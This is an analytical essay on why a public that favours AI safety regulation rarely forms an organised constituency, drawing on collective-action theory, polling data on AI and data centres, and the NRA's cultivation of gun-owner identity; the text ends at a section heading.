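# Building political constituencies for AI safety regulation: public opinion, identity and advocacy coalitions

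## What a political constituency is, and why a worried public rarely becomes one

A political constituency is a group of people who share an interest or an identity, have organised, and reward or punish politicians over it. The word can also mean the voters of one electoral district. A Florida senator's constituency in that sense is the whole state, but the constituencies that matter to the senator on a given bill may be retired people or sugar growers. Most people tell pollsters that governments should regulate AI, but few of them vote, give money or organise on that view, so legislators have little reason to fear them or count on them.

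*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter on interest groups in the textbook The Political Analyst's Toolkit, describes a politically organised group as one that understands its interests, can turn them into a practical programme, can act together for it, and can then reward the politicians who help and punish those who do not. Strong feeling alone does not give a group these abilities. The members of the Occupy movement, who camped near Wall Street from September 2011, were angry about bank bailouts and inequality, but some of them rejected workable demands on principle and others rejected leaders. The chapter concludes that they left no trace on American public policy. That may be harsh, since talk of "the 99%" outlived the camps, but it is hard to name a vote in Congress that the movement changed.

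Advocates often count poll majorities, audiences and coalitions as support, though these can fall short of this definition. A majority in a poll may share only an opinion. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favour stronger background checks at gun shows, but Congress has voted the idea down several times, which The Political Analyst's Toolkit attributes to the organisation of gun owners. An audience shares a source of information, but the million subscribers of a video channel about AI risk become a constituency only when a legislator has reason to believe that their votes or donations depend on what the legislator does. A coalition is an alliance of organisations and may have very few people behind it.

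### What AI safety rules require

AI safety rules give developers of the most capable AI systems legal duties such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The standard American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

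The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

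California's law has a similar framework requirement, and it forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An earlier draft, preserved in the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Illinois has since included audits in a comparable law, SB 315. California gives developers 15 days to file an incident report, while New York gives them three, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

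Almost everyone stands to benefit from AI safety rules, but by a small and uncertain amount, while the companies that must comply are few and know the rules apply to them. The economist Mancur Olson explained sixty years ago why that difference in numbers favours the companies.

### Olson's collective action problem

Social scientists had tended to assume that people with a common interest would act on it together. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this does not follow, even if all the members of a group are rational and self-interested and agree on the goal and how to reach it. If the group wins, every member benefits, whether or not they helped, and in a large group one member's help is too small to decide the outcome. Each member therefore does best to leave the work to the others, and the work does not get done unless somebody coerces the members or offers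 them a separate reward for contributing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

An invented example shows how lopsided the incentives can be. Suppose a safety rule is worth $10 to each of 100 million people and costs five firms $200 million each, so the total benefit and the total cost are both $1 billion. Suppose also that every $1 million spent on lobbying and advertising shifts the chance of passage by one percentage point in the direction the spender wants, and that smaller sums shift it in proportion. Someone with a stake of *b* dollars who shifts the chance by Δ*p* then expects to gain *b* × Δ*p*.

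A firm that spends $1 million against the rule cuts the chance of passage by 0.01 and expects to save 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million. That is twice what it spent, even if the other four firms do nothing. A citizen who gives $1 in favour of the rule raises the chance by one hundred-millionth, which is worth one ten-millionth of a dollar to someone with a $10 stake. Even a citizen who gave $1 million would expect only ten cents back. Per dollar spent, the firm's return is 20 million times the citizen's.

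The citizens as a group lose by not contributing. If each gave one cent, they would raise $1 million, and each would expect to gain ten cents from it. Every citizen can see this and still do better by keeping the cent, because the odds are practically the same with the other 99,999,999 cents alone.

Higher stakes do little to solve this problem. On the same invented figures, someone who is certain that the rule would save their life, and who values that life at $10 million, still expects only ten cents from a gift of one dollar. A grave danger therefore doesn't by itself answer Olson's argument. Altruism changes the result, because a donor who counts the gains of all 100 million citizens as equal to their own expects $10 of good from the same dollar. Olson allowed that altruists might act where egoists would not, but thought this possibility "usually of no practical importance". He seems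 to dismiss it too quickly for a cause like AI safety, whose supporters mostly have little of their own money at stake.

The firms also have a free-rider problem, but a milder one. Each gets only a fifth of the benefit its spending brings to the industry, so each will stop spending sooner than the five would if they decided jointly. But five firms can watch one another and strike a bargain, which 100 million citizens cannot do. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, adds that if one member of a group has much more at stake than the rest, it may pay for the common effort alone while the smaller members free-ride. The entry also lists groups that the theory predicts will stay unorganised, and that mostly do: consumers, taxpayers, the unemployed and the poor. No major country has a majority of its consumers in organisations that work mainly for consumers.

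### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's theory concerns who will organise, and James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, worked out what sort of political fight follows. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits go to a few identifiable people or firms or are spread over the population, and by whether their costs are concentrated or spread in the same way. He set out this scheme most fully in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of case studies. Contemporary Thinkers describes the book as a test of the theory that industries capture the agencies meant to regulate them. The four combinations below follow the summary in DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), a law review essay on the book, and the examples are from The Political Analyst's Toolkit.

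| Kind of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Spread | Sugar subsidies: a few growers gain a great deal, each shopper loses a little |
| Entrepreneurial | Spread | Concentrated | Closing tax loopholes |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Workplace safety rules, with unions against employers |
| Majoritarian | Spread | Spread | The creation of Social Security, the federal pension system, in 1935 |

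AI safety rules, like the loopholes, fall under entrepreneurial politics. The name refers to the person who has to take up the cause, because the people who would benefit won't press for it unprompted. Events in California fit this pattern. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill had alarmed prominent politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were worried about antagonizing the big technology companies. When a milder bill, SB 53, came up a year later, some of the largest companies still put millions into a late campaign against it, according to Government Technology.

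Programmes to find and divert large asteroids would protect everybody against an unlikely catastrophe. The Political Analyst's Toolkit classes them as majoritarian because hardly anyone has organised for them and no group really opposes them. The beneficiaries of AI safety rules are just as scattered, but advocates of those rules also face an organised opponent.

Wilson's scheme also has an important gap. As DeLong reports, the legal scholar Peter Schuck asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. A developer can estimate what a reporting duty will cost it, but the people whom the duty will one day save from an AI-assisted attack don't know that they are the ones it will save. An organiser therefore cannot find them the way one can find the neighbours of a leaking chemical plant. The chapter in the *Toolkit* makes the same point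 about the future victims of gun violence.

That chapter also changes Wilson's axes. It argues that who bears the costs and who enjoys the benefits is partly a result of politics, and so a poor starting point for explaining politics. It is better to ask which side has organised. By that measure, AI safety rules have already moved some way towards interest-group politics. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis names three advocacy organisations as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Political Analyst's Toolkit distinguishes organised groups by their resources. Business has money but few votes, mass-membership organisations have votes but little money, and small "public interest" groups have not much of either, though they may speak for many voters who could later mobilise. The sponsors of SB 53 look most like the last of these.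 They had a programme and the skill to get it into a bill, but there is much less sign that they can punish legislators at the polls.

Several things could shift AI safety rules to another part of the grid. Building a constituency means organising the beneficiaries, which would turn the contest into interest-group politics. A disaster might have some of the same effect for a while by focusing public attention on the subject, though organised opponents usually respond by calling for further study until the attention fades. Funding oversight from general taxation would spread the costs and reduce the opposition somewhat; New York instead charges the running costs of its new office to the large developers. If those developers came to value the rules as a barrier against smaller rivals, the result would be client politics, as happened with airlines. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board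 in 1938 to regulate them, and for decades the board kept new competitors out and fares high.

Paul Quirk, who studied under Wilson, points out in The Regulatory Review that Wilson's typology ignores whether an issue sets liberals against conservatives or divides both camps. He thinks nothing is more important to know in a polarised country. If AI safety became one party's issue, its supporters might be well organised and still find that half the legislature had nothing to fear or gain from them.

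### How large groups organise anyway

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are benefits that only members or participants receive. American farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, certification, referrals and insurance. Lobbying is then a by-product of services that people want for themselves. Olson noted that educated and skilled workers have easier access to selective incentives than the poor do, and that professionals usually organised before trade unions emerged.

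A political entrepreneur can also take on the work and expense of starting a group, to advance a cause or a career. People with rare diseases were once too few and too scattered to press for "orphan drugs", treatments whose market is too small to repay a company's research. Drug companies were not asking for subsidies to develop them either. Representative Henry Waxman and others helped the patients to organise. Congress then passed a law, and companies have since developed many orphan drugs.

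An organisation doesn't need dues if a patron, such as a foundation or a rich individual, cares enough about the result to pay its staff. The member with the largest stake plays a similar role in Olson's unequal groups. But an organisation that never had to recruit members may have none to turn out at elections.

Shared identity can make belonging a reward in itself, as it has for many gun owners. A law can also create its own defenders. Retired people are now among the best-organised groups in American politics, and they protect Social Security, which no strong lobby demanded in 1935.

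### Diffuse groups that won

The main objection to Olson is that large, scattered groups have won too often for his theory to be right as it stands. In one well-documented case, the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress closed dozens of tax loopholes, some of them very large. It did so even though the loopholes' beneficiaries were a highly concentrated interest and taxpayers are one of Olson's own examples of a group that stays unorganised. According to The Political Analyst's Toolkit, the reformers succeeded by tying the closures to lower marginal tax rates, which gave well-off taxpayers a definite gain and so made them worth mobilising against those who would lose their loopholes.

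This weakens the conclusion people draw from Olson more than it weakens his reasoning about individuals. In 1986, politicians with purposes of their own assembled a majority on behalf of ordinary taxpayers, who had not organised themselves. Legislators may also serve an unorganised public because they expect it to become angry later and to trace the cause back to them. So a group that cannot organise may still win if someone in office finds it worthwhile to act for it. California and New York both passed AI safety laws in roughly this way, with little sign of a mass membership behind them.

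Such victories can be hard to keep. In 1988 officials and policy specialists persuaded Congress to add catastrophic coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The recipients had not asked for it. When better-off pensioners found that their premiums would rise to pay for it, scattered opposition became widespread and fierce, and Congress repealed the act.

The RAISE Act had a milder version of the same problem. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls a complete rewrite and links to pressure from wealthy AI developers. Legislative leaders won back part of what she had wanted to remove, and the final text, largely in line with California's, became law in March 2026. The law's content was open to bargaining for those nine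 months. Developers took part throughout, but the public that the law protects had no sizeable organisation to represent it.

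## Measuring potential support: what people favour, how much it weighs and what they will do

An organiser who wants to mobilise that public must first judge how many people might take part. Organisers usually rely on polls, but a poll percentage can measure any of three things. Direction is the side a person takes. Salience is how much the issue matters to that person when voting or acting. Willingness to act is the chance that the person will spend time, money or a vote on it. Most published figures on AI measure direction, and they show high support for regulation. The figures are lower when a question asks people to weigh AI against other concerns, and there is much less evidence on what people will do.

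### Which side people take

The simplest way to measure what people favour is to ask them whether they agree with a statement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28. Agreement was highest in China (5.59), the United Kingdom (5.54) and the United States (5.40), and lowest in India (4.77). But people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given in a survey, and this one mentions nothing they would have to give up.

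The two political scientists therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. In December 2025 each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal's purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would draw it up, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both. Random assignment made safety proposals and innovation proposals alike on average in everything else, so any difference in how often people picked them is the effect of the purpose.

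Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety when the two goals really compete. In about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the respondent's pick could not favour either goal, and these pairs pull the average towards 50%. If *p* is the share who picked safety in the other 57% of pairs, then

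0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56

and *p* is about 0.61. A majority of roughly 60 to 40 is solid, but it is well short of the 80% or 90% that advocates like to quote.

Some people held even this preference weakly. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so being listed first increased a proposal's chance of selection a little over half as much as having a safety purpose did. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, though estimated preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger among those who passed. Innovation proposals received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so a preference for safety need not mean opposition to rules that promote AI.

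Ideology made no measurable difference to people's choices or to whether they wanted regulation at all, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected left-leaning people to be keener on government authority. Perceptions of AI mattered much more. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally preferred safety more strongly. Highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals preferred it less strongly than everyone else did. On this evidence, organisers should look for people who are worried about AI rather than people on the left. However, the ideology score is based on three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. It does not measure party loyalty, which can divide people who agree about economics.

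Preferences varied across the seven countries. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. China showed a preference in the same direction that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072), though it was significant without the survey weights. Chinese, German, British and American respondents wanted governments rather than firms to write the rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Chinese respondents favoured national over international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This makes it harder to build a constituency for an AI treaty, because the two countries that matter most to such a treaty are the ones where the public did not favour international rules. American voters were also divided in a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley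 about artificial intelligence regulation*, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting it to act independently.

### How wording raises the figure

Support for regulation in a poll can depend largely on the alternative the question offers. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 81% of voters in competitive Senate states preferred regulatory guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. Hardly anyone dislikes the word "guardrails" or favours having no regulation, so a legislator can learn very little from this result about support for a particular bill.

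A better question includes a trade-off. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked American adults in September whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". 86% supported this and 9% opposed it. But slower development is not much of a sacrifice for most of these people, since 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The question would be a stronger test of support if it asked them to give up something they wanted, such as cheaper medicine or a lead over a rival country.

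In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports for Fox News on a survey that asked voters to choose between a careful approach to managing AI's risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. "Careful" is an attractive word, but the question also included the argument that opponents of regulation use most, which suggests that the majority isn't just a product of wording.

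Such a majority can still include people who want different laws. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Advocates of a pause and advocates of reporting requirements could each claim all 77% as supporters, though many of those people might reject one of those policies.

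Researchers can offset some respondents' habit of agreeing with any statement by asking about the same policy in both directions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) combined two statements in favour of slowing AI down with one against government regulation that would do so, and reversed the answers to the last before averaging. Someone who answers 6 out of 7 to every statement without thinking therefore scores (6 + 6 + 2) / 3, or about 4.7, instead of 6. The correction is only partial because two of the three statements favour a slowdown. With equal numbers on each side, the same person would score 4, the midpoint.

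A survey question can also combine two subjects. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter who cares about jobs but has never thought about AI safety has good reason to say yes. The question is also a poor measure of salience, because few people would call it unimportant for a presidential candidate to have a plan.

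### How much the issue weighs

Before the November midterms, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 topics was to their vote. AI was very important to 44% of them, compared with 84% for the economy. It ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. Results were similar in an October Associated Press-NORC poll, in which about four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority and about eight in ten said the same of living costs (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*).

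Questions that make people choose among issues give far lower figures. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports Navigator Research polling in which people named their priorities for the president and Congress, and could evidently name several. In September, 16% named AI, up from 7% the previous December, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, people describe the country's biggest problem in their own words. The category nearest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", has accounted for 1% of answers or less.

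These results are compatible. On a rating question, voters can call any number of issues very important. Pew's 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight of the 16 topics. On a single-choice question, voters can name only the issue they consider most important. If every voter gave the economy a weight of 9 out of 10 and AI a weight of 8, nearly all of them would rate AI very important, but none would choose it on a single-choice question.

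Neither ratings nor single-choice questions measure how much an issue affects votes, because that also depends on the candidates. In the simplest model, an issue's effect on a voter is its weight multiplied by the difference the voter sees between the candidates on it. If a voter ranks the economy first and AI second, but thinks the candidates are equally good on the economy and far apart on AI, AI will decide the vote. If the voter sees no difference between them on AI, the issue will have no effect, however much weight the voter gives it. Ratings therefore exaggerate an issue's effect on votes, and single-choice questions can hide it.

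The November exit polls showed the same split. Voters who had to pick their most important issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second, although those backing Republicans put immigration second (CBS News, 2026). Yet over half of voters called data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI, a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption, which makes the bloc concerned about data centres look less formidable.

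### Data centres and the candidate question

Data centres arouse stronger feelings than AI laws do. Boudreau reports that the share of Americans opposed to a data centre in their own community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026, while strong opposition more than doubled, from 17% to 36%. WPSU's *New poll finds opposition to data centers is growing among Pa. voters* (2026) reports that local opposition in Pennsylvania, which was already higher, rose from 68% in February to 74% in July.

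When Pew asked voters about political leaders who support building data centres nearby, 61% said they dislike such leaders, including 43% who dislike them a lot, and 8% said they like them. This is a better sign of electoral risk than majority support for guardrails, because it measures how voters react to what a politician does and how strongly. But Pew didn't ask voters to weigh this dislike against anything else, so the results don't show how many would abandon their own party's candidate.

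Opposition to data centres is also different from support for AI safety rules. In Boudreau's report, people worried most about energy use and utility bills (44%) and scarce water (38%). A New York Times/Siena poll in September found that 61% of likely voters opposed building AI data centres anywhere in the country. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) lists the leading worries as water or the environment (32%) and local communities and resources (21%), with only 18% naming a general distrust or dislike of AI. An organiser can find a data centre's neighbours as easily as a chemical plant's, but a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power and water, which would not advance testing or incident reporting.

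The most quotable figure for advocates is probably the 71% of registered voters who preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, reported in the headline of Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, the Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy describes the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and would slow AI down a bit and one who is "more go, go, go". The candidates have no party and no other stated views, so the question shows only which approach to AI voters favour.

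Real candidates have a party label, and in the same poll 90% of voters already knew which party they wanted to control the House. Since 51% wanted a Democratic House, at least 20% of voters must have preferred the pro-guardrail candidate without wanting Democrats to win. If Democrats became the party of AI rules, those voters would have to decide which preference mattered more, and the poll cannot show what they would choose.

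### From agreement to a changed vote: an invented district

A worked example with entirely invented numbers shows how quickly a large majority can shrink. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House election in which one candidate supports an AI safety bill and the other opposes it.

| Voters who remain | Invented share of the row above | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who votes | | 300,000 |
| Favour the bill | 80% | 240,000 |
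| Count AI among their few most important issues | 15% | 36,000 |
| Know that the candidates differ on it | 25% | 9,000 |
| Would otherwise vote for the bill's opponent | 40% | 3,600 |
| Switch because of the bill | 10% | 360 |

The candidate who supports the bill gains 360 votes and the opponent loses 360, so the margin moves by 720 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. Because the shares are multiplied together, raising the smallest one can add the most votes. Persuading every voter to favour the bill would raise the number of switchers from 360 to 450, but telling three quarters of the concerned voters where the candidates stand, instead of one quarter, would raise it to 1,080.

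The same calculation applies to opponents. Suppose 10% of voters, or 30,000, oppose the bill, and they care and know more about it than supporters do. Of these, 30% count it among their top issues, 50% of those know the candidates' positions, 40% of those would otherwise back the candidate who supports the bill, and 20% of those switch. That also leaves 360 voters, so the two sides cancel out even though supporters outnumber opponents by eight to one. The example leaves out people who stay at home or turn out because of the issue, and it treats the two candidates' stances as fixed. Still, it shows why a legislator can reasonably vote against a bill that has 80% support in a poll.

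### What people will do

Researchers can measure willingness to act in several ways. They can ask what people have done in the past year, though people exaggerate their civic activity. They can offer a real act inside the survey, such as signing a petition or donating part of the payment for taking part. They can also count donations, letters and paid memberships in the records of the organisations that receive them. Asking people what they would be willing to do is the weakest measure, because they can say yes without having to do anything.

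*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) offered people real petitions to sign, on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. People had a short conversation with an AI system that tried to persuade them, and the researchers compared several persuasion strategies. Depending on the strategy, the conversations raised the share who signed by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Their effect on stated support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 of a standard deviation, and some strategies did not change attitudes significantly.

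So a conversation can get people to sign a petition without changing their minds much, presumably because many of them were already sympathetic and only needed a prompt. A campaign that judges its methods by opinion polls could then discard one that works. The result is also a reason not to predict people's actions from their attitudes. But the petitions were not for AI safety rules, and signing one on the spot is about the easiest political act there is. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same people to write a letter a month later or pay a subscription.

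There is little comparable evidence on donations, letters and membership for AI rules. Advocates could collect it cheaply by taking a random sample of people who say they favour regulation, giving them a real opportunity to write to their representative, and counting how many do. Even a low rate might be useful. In the invented district, 36,000 voters rank AI among their top issues. If 1% of them wrote, their representative would get 360 letters.

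### Whether opinion is dividing by party

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans in nearly every recent American poll, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The figures below are from 2026 and include an item from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, a repeated AI survey in which people could answer "too little", "about the right amount" or "too much".

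| Answer | Democrats, % | Republicans, % | Gap, points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put protecting the public interest first | 83 | 77 | 6 | Fox News |
| Would not support a local data centre | 63 | 53 | 10 | Boudreau |
| AI is very important to their vote | 54 | 34 | 20 | Pew Research Center |
| "Too little" | 80 | 58 | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose building AI data centres in the US | 75 | 47 | 28 | TechRadar |
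| Oppose a local data centre | 85 | 55 | 30 | WSHU |
| Dislike leaders who support local data centres | 75 | 44 | 31 | Pew Research Center |

Some of the variation in partisan gaps comes from differences in method. Pew groups people by which party's congressional candidates they support, while the groups in TechRadar's article follow the 2024 presidential vote. Navigator and Quinnipiac both asked about local data centres in September, but Navigator found a gap of 10 points and Quinnipiac found one of 30. Comparing a small gap in one pollster's spring survey with a large gap in another's autumn survey can therefore suggest a polarisation that never happened.

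If opinion is dividing by party, the gap between Democrats and Republicans should widen when a pollster repeats the same question to comparable samples. On Annenberg's item, the gap narrowed from 24 points in February–March 2026 to 22 in June–July, as the "too little" share rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. With about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans in each round, the change in the gap has a margin of error of nearly eight points, even if the samples are treated as simple random ones. The true gap could therefore have shrunk by almost ten points or grown by five or six. Two rounds a few months apart are too few to establish a trend, and the first took place when the AI campaigns of the 2026 election were still at an early stage.

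Other trend data cover a longer period but are not broken down by party. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By September the figure was 53%. Opinion of AI as a whole may have levelled off while opposition to data centres was growing, but national averages do not show whether both parties moved together or one accounted for most of the change.

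Republicans and Democrats seem to differ more over government action than over AI itself. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials consistently supported regulation, including safety measures, less than Democratic officials did, although the two parties had fairly similar views of AI's effects. The Fox News poll of May 2026 shows a similar pattern among voters. The parties differed by six points on putting the public interest first, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. Shared worry about AI may therefore become a partisan dispute once a bill specifies which authority will act.

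Evidence from Germany also qualifies the finding that ideology has no effect. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed 1,506 telephone interviews from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought existing policy was adequate and on their political alignment, measured by voting intention. Lundgren and Tallberg averaged over seven countries and measured ideology by economic beliefs, so both results can be right. A measure based on votes is more useful to an American organiser.

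Neither American party clearly leads on AI yet. Voters in the Quinnipiac poll trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%, but another 29% saw no difference or gave no opinion, the highest such share among the poll's seven issues. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on data centres by 42% to 40%. Salience is more lopsided. If the two parties had equal numbers of supporters, then by Pew's figures about six in ten of the voters who call AI very important would be Democrats. The other four in ten would be enough for a constituency in both parties. But only about a third of Republican voters call AI very important, even on a measure that overstates the importance of every issue, and that would matter to a Republican legislator worried about a primary.

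## How a group identity becomes political: gun owners and the National Rifle Association

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules on AI, and for decades they have said the same about guns. In more than two dozen surveys between 1959 and 1994, roughly 70% to 80% of respondents favoured requiring a police permit to buy a gun (Goss, 2006, *Disarmed*). No federal law requires one. The usual explanation is that gun owners who oppose such laws write, call and vote on the issue, while most people who support them do not. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues that this commitment arose because the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's most prominent gun organisation, spent decades turning gun ownership into an identity that people would defend.

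### Why people defend a group

A social identity is the part of people's self-image that comes from belonging to groups, such as a nation, a religion or a workplace team. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces social identity theory to experiments by the psychologist Henri Tajfel on English schoolboys in the early 1970s. Tajfel told the boys he was grouping them by something trivial, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but he actually grouped them at random. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only which group they were in. The boys favoured their own group although they gained nothing personally, and some gave it less than they could have so that it would be further ahead of the other group.

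The result has held up reasonably well. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes a 2025 study that found such favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied. The favouritism also grows when members feel they share a common fate. But people who favour their group in a laboratory won't necessarily take political action, such as writing to a senator. *Online Discussion and the Moral Pathway to Identity Politicization and Collective Action* explains that for an identity to become political, members must also see that they share a grievance and blame an opponent for it.

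A threat to the group can overcome Olson's collective action problem where a policy argument cannot. People persuaded that a bill would reduce crime can still leave the letter-writing to others, but people who feel their group is under attack may write anyway because they value defending it whatever the outcome. Anger adds urgency, and people generally feel a threatened loss more keenly than a possible gain.

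Good evidence on this comes from party politics. In *Expressive Partisanship*, Huddy, Mason and Aarøe (2015) asked whether people campaign for a party because of its policies or because they feel it is part of who they are. They measured this feeling with questions such as how often people say "we" instead of "they" when talking about the party. Across four surveys, this feeling predicted campaign activity better than strong policy views did. In two of the surveys, people also read an invented blog post predicting lasting victory or defeat for their party. Those who identified strongly with the party got angrier than weaker partisans when the post predicted defeat, while strong policy views made much less difference. Threats to the party also made partisans angrier than threatened defeats on issues such as health care.

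These experiments may underestimate people who care about issues. In a summary of Huddy and colleagues, the Polarization Research Lab points out that the surveys covered only a few issues and combined the answers. Someone who cared intensely about one issue and hardly at all about the rest would have seemed only moderately concerned, but an organiser for AI safety rules hopes to find exactly this sort of person. The researchers also could not assign identities at random, so campaigning may strengthen people's party identity as well as result from it.

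### What Lacombe compared

Lacombe compared what the NRA's leaders told their members with what gun owners said in public. For the leaders, he collected the editorials in *American Rifleman*, the association's main magazine, from 1930 to 2008. For the gun owners, he used letters to the editor in the New York Times, the Chicago Tribune, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution and the Arizona Republic. *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, gives a total of more than 3,200 letters for and against gun regulation.

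The online appendix to his book on the NRA, *Coding Rules and Examples*, explains how he turned these texts into data. He first used topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words that occur together, to pick out the 422 editorials (of 872) that were mainly about gun control. He then answered a set of yes-or-no questions about each text:

- Does it build an identity, by giving gun owners good qualities or supporters of gun control bad ones?
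- Does it describe a law by its effect on gun owners' lives and values? The claim that a law won't reduce crime doesn't count, but the claim that it will leave families unable to protect themselves does.
- Does it portray gun owners or their rights as under threat? (He asked this only of editorials.)
- Does it ask readers to do something? (Also only of editorials.)

Such judgements are partly subjective, so a research assistant separately coded a random tenth of the texts. The two coders agreed 86% of the time. They would have agreed a little under half the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa score of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

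By this measure, 80% of the editorials promoted a gun-owner identity. Lacombe reports in Good Authority (2017) that nearly three quarters presented regulation as an attack on that identity. Nearly two thirds of the letters against gun control also used identity language, describing "us gun owners" as patriotic or courageous and the other side as radicals or elitists. Far fewer than half of the letters in favour of gun control used similar language, usually to cast the NRA as a villain. Fewer than a quarter of the letters in favour mentioned how the law would affect the writer's own life and values.

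The timing also fits his argument. The sociologist David Yamane, in Gun Culture 2.0's *On "The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners" by the National Rifle Association*, notes that flattering words appeared in the editorials before gun owners used them in letters. The most common were "law abiding", "peaceable" and "patriotic". As Yamane observes, most of these words have no inherent connection with guns, since criminals own guns too, so somebody had to make the connection.

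Lacombe's appendix also shows that the NRA's leaders were more likely to call on readers to act when they described a threat. He estimates that an editorial that discussed policy and used identity language had about a 13% chance of containing a call to action if it described no threat, and about a 51% chance if it did. Identity language by itself made no statistically significant difference. These estimates describe what the leaders wrote and don't measure how many readers acted.

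### What the comparison cannot prove

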